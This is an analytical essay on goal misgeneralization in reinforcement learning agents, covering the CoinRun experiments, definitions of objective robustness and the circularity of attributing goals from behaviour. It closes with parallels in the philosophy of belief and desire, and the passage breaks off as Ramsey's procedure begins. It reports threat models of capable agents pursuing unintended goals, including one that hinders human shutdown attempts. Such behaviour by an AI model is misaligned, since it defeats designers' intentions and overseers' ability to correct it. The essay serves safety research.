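# Circularity in defining goal misgeneralization through retained capabilities

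## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new situation

Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine learning system that did well in training meets a new situation and still acts skilfully but gets a bad result, because it now uses its skill to pursue a goal its designers never intended. AI safety researchers contrast it with capability misgeneralization, where the new situation leaves the system unable to do much of anything. Much of the evidence about both comes from simple video games and simulated worlds, where an experimenter can change one thing and observe the effect.

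### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example is CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin is at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates as many levels as needed, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

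The agent learns to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At every step it receives the picture on the screen and produces an action, such as moving right or jumping. A neural network computes its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. When the character touches the coin, the game returns a number called the reward, here 10, and nothing else earns any. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Getting the coin is the intended goal, meaning what the designers trained the agent to achieve. Nobody tells the agent this or what a coin is, so the reward is its only information about the goal.

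Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in this way for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to dodge the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put it in new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. A distribution shift is a change like this between the situations an agent trained in and those it now meets.

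After the shift, the agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes bumped into the coin on the way, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as well as before. In training, going for the coin and going for the right-hand end had required the same actions and earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. Koch and colleagues suspect that the network learned to go for the right-hand end because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule to act on.

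An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it, because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level where the agent missed the coin, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. That episode alone would be weak evidence, but together with the random program's score it makes a good case that the agent collected most of the coins by accident.

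### Capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization

An agent can also fail in the moved-coin levels by running into a monster or getting stuck partway through. Koch and colleagues recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin but reached the end. Capability can also fail when the coin hasn't been moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later presentation of the same work by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives an example in which changing the image contrast corrupted the agent's view of the game.

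*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the plainest wording of the distinction, which it calls informal. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently outside the situations it trained in. In goal misgeneralization, its behaviour there "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". The distinction uses two ideas. A retained capability is a competence that the agent showed in training and still has after the shift. An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to the agent to explain its behaviour. For example, observers attributed the goal "reach the right-hand end" to the CoinRun agent after watching it play, though nobody had written that goal into it.

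A wrong goal can also be to collect objects rather than to reach a place. Koch and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests, where opening a chest earned reward and used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by seeking out keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. In some runs, it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it already held. The researchers describe the agent as a key collector, which fits most of this behaviour well. The attempt to collect pictures of keys is harder to classify, because the agent might be pursuing keys too eagerly or might be mistaking the pictures for keys.

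The same agent can fail in either way, depending on what changes in its situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional simulated world full of obstacles. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, which changed each time and which it did not know in advance. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they kept its view normal but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully. It kept following as its reward fell further below zero, even though it could observe its past reward. The paper classes the first failure as capability misgeneralization and the second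 as goal misgeneralization.

### Where the terms come from

Informal discussion of the problem goes back at least to 2016. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) gives the simplest picture of the distinction. This short note grew out of joint work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on systems that learn to pursue objectives of their own. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, namely how far performance drops when conditions change, so more of it is always better. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". In a new situation, a system can keep or lose its skill, and it can keep or lose its fit with the intended goal. More robust capabilities may then make things worse, since a system that stays skilled while its goal drifts may be less desirable than one that becomes thoroughly confused.

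The single axis has a clear measure, the difference in performance on the intended goal before and after the shift. Mikulik acknowledged that there was not yet "an obvious way to ground" the two axes in measurable quantities, and he offered the two-axis picture as an intuition he found compelling.

Hubinger then coined the term "objective robustness", and Koch and colleagues used it in 2021 for what they described as the first experimental demonstrations. An agent suffered an "objective robustness failure" if it scored badly in the new environment because it continued to act capably while appearing to optimize something other than the intended reward. Koch and colleagues called the objective an agent appears to optimize, judged from its behaviour, its behavioural objective. They did not assume that the network explicitly represented this objective.

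Rohin Shah suggested the current name, "goal misgeneralization". Koch and colleagues adopted it when they revised their paper in 2022, partly to avoid having two terms for the same problem and partly to distinguish it from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stressed the same contrast for a general audience in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. A system that exploits a badly chosen reward does what its designers rewarded, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on a correctly chosen reward once the coin has moved.

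The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has since adopted the idea. A panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. It lists goal misgeneralization as one way an AI system can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and its example is the agent that ignored the coin. The glossary defines goal misgeneralization as a training failure in which the system learns a goal that fits its training examples but carries over wrongly to new ones. This definition leaves out continued competence, which is what distinguishes the agent at the right-hand wall from the agent in the lava, though the omission may be harmless in a glossary for policymakers.

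Researchers who still work on the problem keep the condition. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for example, defines goal misgeneralisation as competent performance toward unintended goals on unfamiliar inputs, and tests whether agents behave in such an orderly way. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes that held two objects at once, covering 276 pairings, many with shapes or colours the agent had never met. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairings. The choices were this predictable even though nothing in training had rewarded a consistent choice between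 two objects. The orderly kind of failure therefore also occurs outside CoinRun, at least among small agents in small mazes.

### Why the label matters

The distinction matters mainly because the two failures can do different amounts of harm. Koch and colleagues argue that an incapable agent can cause only accidents, as when a self-driving car fails to brake. An agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its skills to bring about outcomes its designers would consider arbitrarily bad, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Mikulik gives the example of an agent skilled enough to hinder human attempts to shut it down. The sphere-visiting agent is a small-scale example. It earned a heavily negative reward by competently following the bad partner, whereas an agent that does nothing or acts at random in that world usually earns 0 or 1.

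This argument is sound as far as it goes, although "only accidents" understates how much harm accidents can do. An incompetent controller in a chemical plant could do far more damage than a competent agent in a maze. How much the argument matters in practice also depends on how often capable systems fail by competently pursuing a wrong goal, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this question in language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into a part that was the same on every attempt and a part that varied. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of error that varied. Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady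 pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, their measure does not cleanly separate goal failures from capability failures, because an agent that walks into the same wall every time is perfectly consistent but still incompetent. The result does suggest that nobody should assume a capable model's failure is a goal failure without examining it.

The remedies differ as well. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plans using one learned component to predict what will happen after each action and another to score the predicted outcomes. If the agent fails because its predictions are poor, better predictions will probably help. But if the scoring is systematically off, better predictions will make things worse, because the agent will plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome. An engineer who mistakes the second failure for the first could therefore make the system more dangerous.

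The original CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, which gave it skills that carried over to new ones, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Koch and colleagues therefore trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The higher the percentage, the less often the agent reached the end without the coin. Adding more levels with the coin at the right-hand end could hardly have had that effect, however many obstacles they contained. The two kinds of failure may also change differently as systems grow larger. One commenter on *2-D Robustness* expected capability failures to go away and alignment failures to get worse, which would make the label a guide to where research effort should go.

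All of this assumes that an observer can tell the two kinds of failure apart. Another reader in the same discussion doubted this early on, and asked whether any failures of capability were not also failures of objective. The commenter gave the example of robots that plan by searching through possible movements. These robots often do badly in new surroundings because the search is too hard for them, so it seems natural to blame their ability. But the commenter granted that a determined sceptic could always describe the robot as succeeding at some stranger goal.

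This worry applies to CoinRun too, even though the trained agent is plainly skilled at running and jumping. The rule for sorting its failures counted a run as capable when the agent reached the right-hand end, which was the goal that observers had attributed to it. Judged by the intended goal, a run past the coin to the far wall is a failure, just like one that ends in lava. An observer must therefore decide which task to judge the agent on before saying that it stayed competent.

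## How the definitions of goal misgeneralization become circular

The work that first defined these terms judged an agent on a task chosen by watching what the agent did. This is a natural choice because nobody writes a goal into a trained network. But an observer then needs a goal before judging the agent's competence, and some view of its competence before naming the goal.

### Two definitions with the same dependence

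Hubinger published a set of linked definitions on a forum for alignment researchers in November 2020. He defined an agent's behavioural objective as the one that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. He called an agent capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the situations it trained in.

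To define objective robustness, he imagined an agent that pursued its behavioural objective without mistakes. The agent is objective robust if the results would be acceptable by the standard of the objective its designers trained it on. A capability failure then means that the agent falls short of its own objective, while a goal failure means that even perfect pursuit of that objective would give unacceptable results.

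Langosco and colleagues kept this structure in 2022. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if, after a shift, it scores badly on the intended reward R but is still capable and appears to optimize a different behavioural objective, R′. They also gave a formal version that weighs many candidate rewards, but for CoinRun and the mazes they just proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour.

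Of the two goals in this definition, R causes less trouble, because the designers can say what they intended. Sometimes they have to say it late. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralization only on the condition that the designers meant lines and not yellow things, which the reward had never settled. But at least there is someone to ask. Nobody can answer for R′, so an observer has to work it out, and this takes two steps:

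1. Competence needs a goal. Walking to a wall is neither skilful nor clumsy until someone names the place the walker was trying to reach. "The agent does well" is short for "the agent does well at G", and it is neither true nor false until an observer fills in G.
2. The observer infers G from competent behaviour. A goal that the agent constantly fails to reach would be a poor explanation of what it does, so the observer looks for a goal that the agent does well at.

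Together these make "the agent is still competent" mean that the agent does well at whatever it does well at.

Goal misgeneralization arises only when the training behaviour fits more than one goal, so an observer has to choose between those goals by looking at what the agent does after the shift. That is the same behaviour whose competence is in question. The circularity would be harmless if the observer could identify the goal from the training behaviour alone, because the behaviour after the shift would then be new evidence, and the agent could fail the test.

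### One walk along a corridor

Suppose a corridor has seven cells, numbered from left to right. In training, the coin was always in cell 7, and the agent always walked there. An experimenter now puts the coin in cell 2 and the agent in cell 4. The agent walks to cell 7 and stays there. It started two cells from the coin and ended up five cells away.

At least four different agents would take this walk, and all four would have behaved identically in training.

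| The agent | Goal to judge it by | Result after the shift | Retained capability? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken coin-seeker: wants the coin and thinks it is in cell 7 | The coin | Misses it | Walking yes, locating the coin no | Capability, or neither |
| Cell-7 seeker: wants to be in cell 7 | Cell 7 | Reaches it by the shortest route | Yes | Goal |
| Bad planner: wants the coin, knows where it is, plans badly | The coin | Misses it | No | Capability |
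| Right-mover: has only a habit of moving right | None | Nothing to score | Only if a habit counts as a capability | Goal, if appearances are enough; otherwise neither |

The cell-7 seeker is the textbook case. It could get to cell 7 in training and it still can.

The bad planner might have a search procedure that considers moves to the right first and accepts whatever route it finds there. The flaw didn't show in training because the coin was always on the right. The agent showed one competence in training, getting to the coin, and has now lost it. An observer who sees only the path will see no sign of this, because the agent's bad plan for reaching cell 2 is also a perfect plan for reaching cell 7.

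The mistaken coin-seeker is harder to classify. It walks efficiently to where it believes the coin is. If capability means acting well given one's beliefs, this agent has kept all of its capability and also has the intended goal, so its failure is neither a capability failure nor goal misgeneralization. If capability includes finding out where things are, the agent has lost some of it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. This doesn't settle the classification either, because the agent may know how a step changes its position and that coins bring reward, and be wrong only about where this coin is.

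The right-mover has no goal to be competent at, even though it scores perfectly on "be in cell 7". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna on this possibility. She described "goal misgeneralization" as something of a shorthand, because a system in the known examples may be "just following the wrong heuristic". Langosco and colleagues' definition still covers the right-mover, because it only requires an agent to *appear* to optimize R′.

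They acknowledged that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than for the right-hand end, and they ran further tests that favoured the right-hand end. For their main purpose, they wrote, it was enough to show that "a plausible proxy objective exists". A proxy is a goal that goes together with the intended one in training. In the corridor, "be in cell 7" is a plausible proxy no matter which of the four agents took the walk. This standard is enough to show that the training reward did not determine what the agent would do, but not that the agent had a wrong goal.

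### Why every failure is a success at something

So far, nothing limits the goals an observer may attribute. Without a limit, any failure can count as goal misgeneralization under the definitions. The proof uses a reward function that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) introduced for a related purpose.

Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that always responds to the same situation with the same action. Call it π, and define a reward function from it:

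R_π(s, a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes in situation s, and 0 if a is any other action.

No policy can earn more than 1 per step under R_π, so none can earn more than T over T steps. The policy π earns 1 at every step, so it is optimal. This is true in every environment, so it holds after any distribution shift. A policy that departs from π even once earns less, so R_π is not a trivial reward under which all behaviour is equally good.

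For the agent in the corridor, R_π gives a reward of 1 for stepping right in cells 4, 5 and 6, and for staying put in cell 7. That looks much like a goal, but an agent that stepped right in cell 4 and left in cell 5, pacing between the two forever, would also be perfect by its own R_π. So would a CoinRun agent that jumps into the lava. If rewards like these count as goals, every failure of a deterministic agent is the competent pursuit of some other goal, and none is capability misgeneralization, because the observer derives the goal from the same behavior it is used to judge.

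An observer can also do the opposite, insisting that the agent wants the coin and blaming every miss on its planning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result that covers both cases. They were studying how a machine might infer people's values, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule for turning a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it is only the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The walk to cell 7 therefore fits an agent that wants to reach cell 7 and plans well, one that wants the coin and plans badly, and one that wants to avoid cell 7 but reliably does the opposite of what it wants. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole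 policy. Preferring the simplest pair may not help either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, the simplest pairs include useless ones, such as R_π with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart with the opposite reward that is about as simple. The simplicity result depends on a choice of "reasonable" programming language, so it is not a full proof. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which no amount of behaviour can supply.

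William_S, a commenter on Mikulik's note, proposed a measure of capability that would rely less on human judgment. An experimenter would infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour after the shift, train a new system until it did as well on that reward as the original, and count the training steps. More steps would mean more capability. This gives a sensible result for the agent that paces between cells 4 and 5, which would rate as having little capability because a new system would quickly learn to pace. But the count measures how hard behaviour is to learn, even if the behaviour is useless. An agent that gives an arbitrary, fixed response to each picture on the screen would rate as highly capable, because a new system might need very long training to match it.

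### What "perfect" and "performs well" leave open

Readers on the forums found several of these gaps quickly. One commenter objected when a later post introduced the same definition of the behavioural objective with the words "more formally". The commenter did not know what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be, and asked whether it assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal or allows for biases, how it determines which actions were open to the agent, and how it breaks ties between reward functions that fit the training data equally well. The reply from the post's side was that the commenter was right and that "more formally" did not belong there.

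In the corridor, the conclusion depends on the answers to these questions. A method that assumes an optimal agent with true beliefs cannot infer that the agent's goal is the coin after it walks to cell 7, because an optimal coin-seeker would have gone left. The method rules out in advance an agent that wants the coin but plans badly or has false beliefs, so its finding that the agent kept its capabilities follows from the assumption. A method that allows for biases and false beliefs keeps the coin as a possible goal, but then requires some other basis for choosing between goals.

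Another commenter, responding to several of Hubinger's definitions, asked what counts as performing "well". The commenter argued that no agent can do very well outside its training unless the new situations are limited in some way. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats the others on average across all possible problems. The commenter also tested Hubinger's claim that an agent with a good behavioural objective and robust capabilities will do nothing catastrophic. The counterexample was a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous system. It is unclear how this person's capabilities fail to be robust. Like the mistaken coin-seeker, the researcher has a good goal, plenty of skill, and a false belief that leads to the skill being used with bad results. Hubinger's claim holds only if false beliefs count as a lack of capability, and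 then an observer has to know what the agent believes before judging its capabilities.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, raised the objection that bears most directly on the circle. He was responding to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), a forum post that proposed replacing capability robustness with "inner robustness". An agent has inner robustness if it keeps pursuing its mesa-objective, which is the objective of an optimizing process that training has produced inside the network. Harris agreed with the proposal. Suppose, he argued, that the experiments so far are consistent with three objectives, X, Y and Z. To measure the agent's capability at X, a researcher changes the situation and sees how well the agent does at X. If it does badly, the researcher may record a loss of capability. But X may never have been the agent's objective, and may have seemed to be only because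 there were so few experiments. The corridor is an example, with "get the coin" as X and "be in cell 7" as Y. Harris at first used "mesa-objective" for the goal an agent would reveal across every possible environment, and "behavioural objective" for whatever fits a limited set of tests. He later swapped the two labels and said the argument still held.

Inner robustness would provide a standard for competence that does not come from the behaviour being judged, but it applies only to agents with an internal optimizing process. The right-mover has no such process, and Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without one. They do not claim to have found one in their own agents. A definition based on inner objectives would therefore not settle whether the best-known example of goal misgeneralization qualifies.

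### Whether to keep the distinction

One reader of Mikulik's note asked why two axes are better than one if nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward function. A single axis that measures how far performance on the intended goal drops avoids the circularity, because it doesn't require attributing a goal to the agent. Everyone can agree, for example, that the agent in the corridor missed the coin. But the single axis gives the same score to the agent that walked to cell 7 and the agent that paced between cells 4 and 5, although these two probably need different repairs.

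Rohin Shah came to a similar preference for a different reason. In an opinion on Hubinger's definitions that he drafted for his *Alignment Newsletter* in 2020, he expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models. He didn't expect a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness, so he preferred not to separate them as much as Hubinger did. His forecast could be right and the distinction still meaningful, just as a student's marks can rise smoothly while some of the remaining errors come from misreading the question and others from bad arithmetic. Within two years, Shah had helped to write a definition of goal misgeneralization that tests capability separately, by quick tuning.

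A commenter replying to the reader under Mikulik's note thought the reader had taken too much from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem shows that the naive way of splitting behaviour into capabilities and objectives fails without further assumptions. "But we have additional information all the time!" the commenter wrote. People can tell when someone else fails through incompetence rather than bad intentions. Researchers can often make a good guess about a model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples) or by prompting it differently. Sometimes they also know the planner, as with robots that plan by search. Engineers write the robot's reward function, and they know that its search often gets stuck when it starts from a poor route. Anyone who assumed the planner was optimal would infer a reward function different from the one the engineers wrote.

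The robot is the commenter's best case because engineers can know its goal without inferring it from how the robot performs. They can read the reward function in the code, give the planner more time, and see whether the failure goes away. Nobody can do this with the CoinRun agent, which uses a single network to turn images into actions.

Even when an agent has explicit targets, its capabilities and goals may be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets to themselves and then plan how to reach them. It accepts the distinction as "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", with capability as competence in carrying out targets and the goal side as the validity of the targets. But its remedy, which makes the agent better at judging whether it can reach a proposed target, reduces both kinds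 of failure. That judgment depends on the agent's understanding of what it can do, which is a capability, and better judgment also leads the agent to choose fewer bad targets. An engineer therefore could not tell from the improvement which kind of failure the agent had.

The remark about people judging each other is true, but it does not count against the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann also observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, and they infer that people must share normative assumptions. Those assumptions developed among creatures with similar bodies and needs, and they may apply poorly to a network trained on game levels. Fine-tuning and prompting produce more behaviour, which helps only an observer who already has some idea how a cell-7 seeker's responses would differ from a bad planner's. The commenter is right that these sources justify keeping the distinction,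 but anyone who uses it should say which source their verdict came from.

### A circle in the meaning and a circle in the evidence

Both definitions and evidence can be circular here. Definitions are circular when each term is defined only by the other. Hubinger's post explained "intent alignment" in terms of "outer alignment" and outer alignment in terms of intent alignment, until a reader pointed this out and he rewrote one of the definitions. Evidence is circular when the terms are clear enough but one claim can be checked only by assuming the other, a problem that rewriting a definition cannot fix.

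The definitions of behavioural objective and capability robustness are circular as long as "perfect" is left unspecified and any reward function is allowed, but they need not stay that way. Two unknown numbers can depend on each other and still have definite values if there are enough equations. p(R) = π is one equation with two unknowns, the planner p and the reward R. A rule about which planners or rewards are admissible would supply the missing condition, though the result would depend on whether the rule is a good one.

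Another way to avoid the circularity is to specify the goal first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) does this in its proofs, where an agent is robustly capable only with respect to a given utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. One proof starts with two utility functions, the training objective U and a rival Ũ. The same policies are best for both in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent that is robustly capable with respect to Ũ everywhere is just as capable with respect to U in training, so training may well produce it, but it misgeneralizes in the other situation. If the goal is the coin under U and cell 7 under Ũ, this agent is the cell-7 seeker. The argument isn't circular because Ũ is specified from the start, but someone observing a trained network can't stipulate what the network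 is good at.

Experimenters can partly avoid the circularity by naming the rival goal themselves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores each agent on a proxy goal that was never used in training, to check that poor scores come from a wrong goal rather than incapable behaviour. In a keys-and-chests maze the proxy goal was hard to specify, so the paper counts the keys the agent is carrying. The relevant levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The paper concludes that the agents kept enough capability to pursue the proxy.

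Scoring an agent on a goal chosen in this way tests whether its behaviour is orderly, but not whether the order comes from a goal, a false belief, a bad plan or a habit. In the corridor, an experimenter could predict, before moving the coin, that the agent will go to cell 7. An agent that paced about would prove the prediction wrong, but it holds for all four agents in the table, including the two that want the coin.

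Leaving competence out of the definition does not help either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes goal misgeneralization as the pursuit of an undesired goal that gives good performance in training and bad performance in testing. This drops the word "competently", but "pursuit" raises the same problem. Observers mostly credit an agent with a goal because it is good at getting somewhere, and they have little reason to say that an agent pacing between two cells is pursuing anything. Uuk and colleagues judge the evidence for goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", their label for evidence that supports a risk but has serious weaknesses. Among other things, they checked whether each study's test might be measuring a property other than the intended one.

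Outside toy environments, the two failures can be even harder to separate. Hadshar gives the example of a system that learns from medical images to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the picture. On more varied images, it fails to predict malignancy competently. Hadshar treats this as a wrong goal that leads to a capability failure, and the review gives it as one reason the two are often hard to tell apart. The system still detects rulers well, so whether someone calls it competent depends on the task they have in mind. Hadshar adds that systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to be deployed if their capabilities also fail, but in this case the failure would be caught before deployment only if someone tested the system on images without rulers.

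Hadshar also considers whether the distinction matters, since a sufficiently capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it. This fairly describes harm already done, because the agent in cell 7 has missed the coin under every reading, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next. A mistaken coin-seeker will turn round once it learns that the coin is in cell 2, while an agent that seeks cell 7 will stay where it is.

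## How philosophers attribute beliefs and desires together

An agent that wants the coin and wrongly thinks it is in cell 7 takes the same walk as an agent that wants to be in cell 7, because the difference in their beliefs offsets the difference in their desires. Philosophers met this problem in the 1950s, when some hoped to define belief and desire purely by behaviour. Those definitions failed, but the attempts to replace them produced several methods for working out beliefs and desires together, each of which adds an assumption that does not come from behaviour.

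### No belief without an assumed desire

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that most mental words describe dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. One of his examples was a gardener who expects rain. The gardener leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. On Ryle's account, to expect rain is to be disposed to do things like these.

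In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach replied that a gardener who expects rain does these things only if he wants the garden to do well (quoted in Place, 1999, *Ryle's Behaviorism*). A discontented servant who wanted the garden ruined could expect rain just as firmly and do none of them. Samuel Johnson once did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, and Geach imagined him standing there bareheaded, waiting for a threatened shower. Only someone who knew that Johnson wished to do penance could have told that he was expecting rain.

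How a desire affects what someone does depends on their beliefs, and vice versa. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an umbrella. Wanting to stay dry and thinking it might rain lead people to carry one only together.

Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), reached the same conclusion by trying and failing to define expectation, which he thought was among the simplest cases. Suppose that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would satisfy, or that its absence would upset. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. But he might meet her and take her for someone else, so the definition has to add that he recognises her. He might think the railway station is the bus terminal, and then meeting her there could surprise him, so the definition also has to add what he believes about where he is. If he doesn't much care about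 his aunt, missing her may not upset him. Adding "provided he looks for his aunt" deals with that, but looking for someone involves wanting to find them. Every repair uses another psychological term like the one Chisholm was trying to define.

Chisholm found a similar fault in an account of meaning by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Roughly, Carnap had suggested that a speaker's word applies to whatever meets the conditions under which the speaker is willing to use it. Suppose Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". By Carnap's definition, the fox meets the conditions for "Hund", so Karl has made no mistake. The reward function R_π had the same fault, since an observer who derives the standard from the performance can never find an error. Chisholm's obvious repair was to say that "Hund" applies to what Karl *believes* meets the conditions, which brings belief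 back into the definition.

Place, who defended much of Ryle's account, did not think Geach's objection was fatal. He compared belief and desire to voltage and resistance. Nobody can predict the current in a wire from one of these alone, but physicists accept both concepts. Current equals voltage divided by resistance, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, and someone who could only read the current could not work out either value. Physicists solve this by connecting the battery to a resistor whose resistance they know. The comparison is a good one, but it shows that an observer of behaviour needs something equivalent to the known resistor.

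### The trade-off in symbols

Decision theory states the problem exactly. Suppose an agent assigns a probability p(s) to each possible state of the world s, and a utility u(a, s), a number for how good the result would be, to taking act a in state s. It picks the act with the highest expected utility:

V(a) = Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).

Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and define a different agent:

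p′(s) = k(s) p(s) / Z, where Z = Σ_s k(s) p(s), and u′(a, s) = u(a, s) / k(s).

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the new agent works out the expected utility of an act, k(s) cancels in every term:

Σ_s p′(s) u′(a, s) = Σ_s [k(s) p(s) / Z] × [u(a, s) / k(s)] = V(a) / Z.

Z is positive and the same for every act, so both agents rank all acts in the same order.

In an example with two states, rain and dry, k is 9 for rain and 1 for dry. The "rain-hater" in the table thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Applying k turns this agent into a "pessimist", who expects rain but minds getting wet no more than carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

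| | Rain-hater | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Utility of carrying an umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of carrying an umbrella when dry | −2 | −2 |
| Utility of leaving it at home in rain | −18 | −2 |
| Utility of leaving it at home when dry | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of carrying | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected utility of leaving | −4.5 | −1.5 |

Both carry the umbrella. Because Z is 3, each of the pessimist's expected utilities is a third of the rain-hater's, and this would also hold for a raincoat, a taxi or a bet on the weather. New evidence does not distinguish the two either, because a forecast that doubles the odds of rain for one doubles them for the other, and k still cancels.

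But the trade-off has a limit. Because k is positive, the two agents always make the same choice once they know whether it will rain. Both would take the umbrella if it will and leave it behind if it won't. The mistaken coin-seeker and the cell-7 seeker, by contrast, act differently once both know where the coin is. An observer can't tell the rain-hater from the pessimist by any number of umbrella choices.

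In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which shaped most later decision theory, Leonard Savage assumed that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. If so, k must be the same for every state, which settles the probabilities. Bradley (2004) points out in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that how much people value many things does depend on the state. Hot chocolate, for example, is delightful on a cold evening but sickly on a hot day.

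An agent can violate Savage's assumption even when all its choices fit it. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives an example from earlier work. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has an even chance of happening, and who values money in dollars, will be indifferent between two euros if it happens and one euro if it doesn't, since each gives an even chance of two dollars. An observer who assumes that a euro is always worth the same to this person will conclude that they give the event a probability of one third. An observer who watches them bet in dollars will conclude that the probability is one half. Both sets of bets are consistent, so the estimate depends on which currency the observer treats as fixed in value.

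How much this matters depends on the observer's aim. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) grants that assuming equal value across states does no harm if the aim is only to predict which insurance someone will buy, because the competing descriptions give the same predictions. If the aim is to find out what the person believes, the assumption is reasonable only when the observer is confident that the person has no stake in which state comes about. Classifying an agent's failures also requires finding out what the agent believes, because the classification depends on whether a belief or a desire went wrong.

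### Ramsey's procedure

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already proposed a way to avoid this circularity in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). His fixed reference point was what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how good the agent thinks anything else is. Bradley reconstructs the procedure in four steps.

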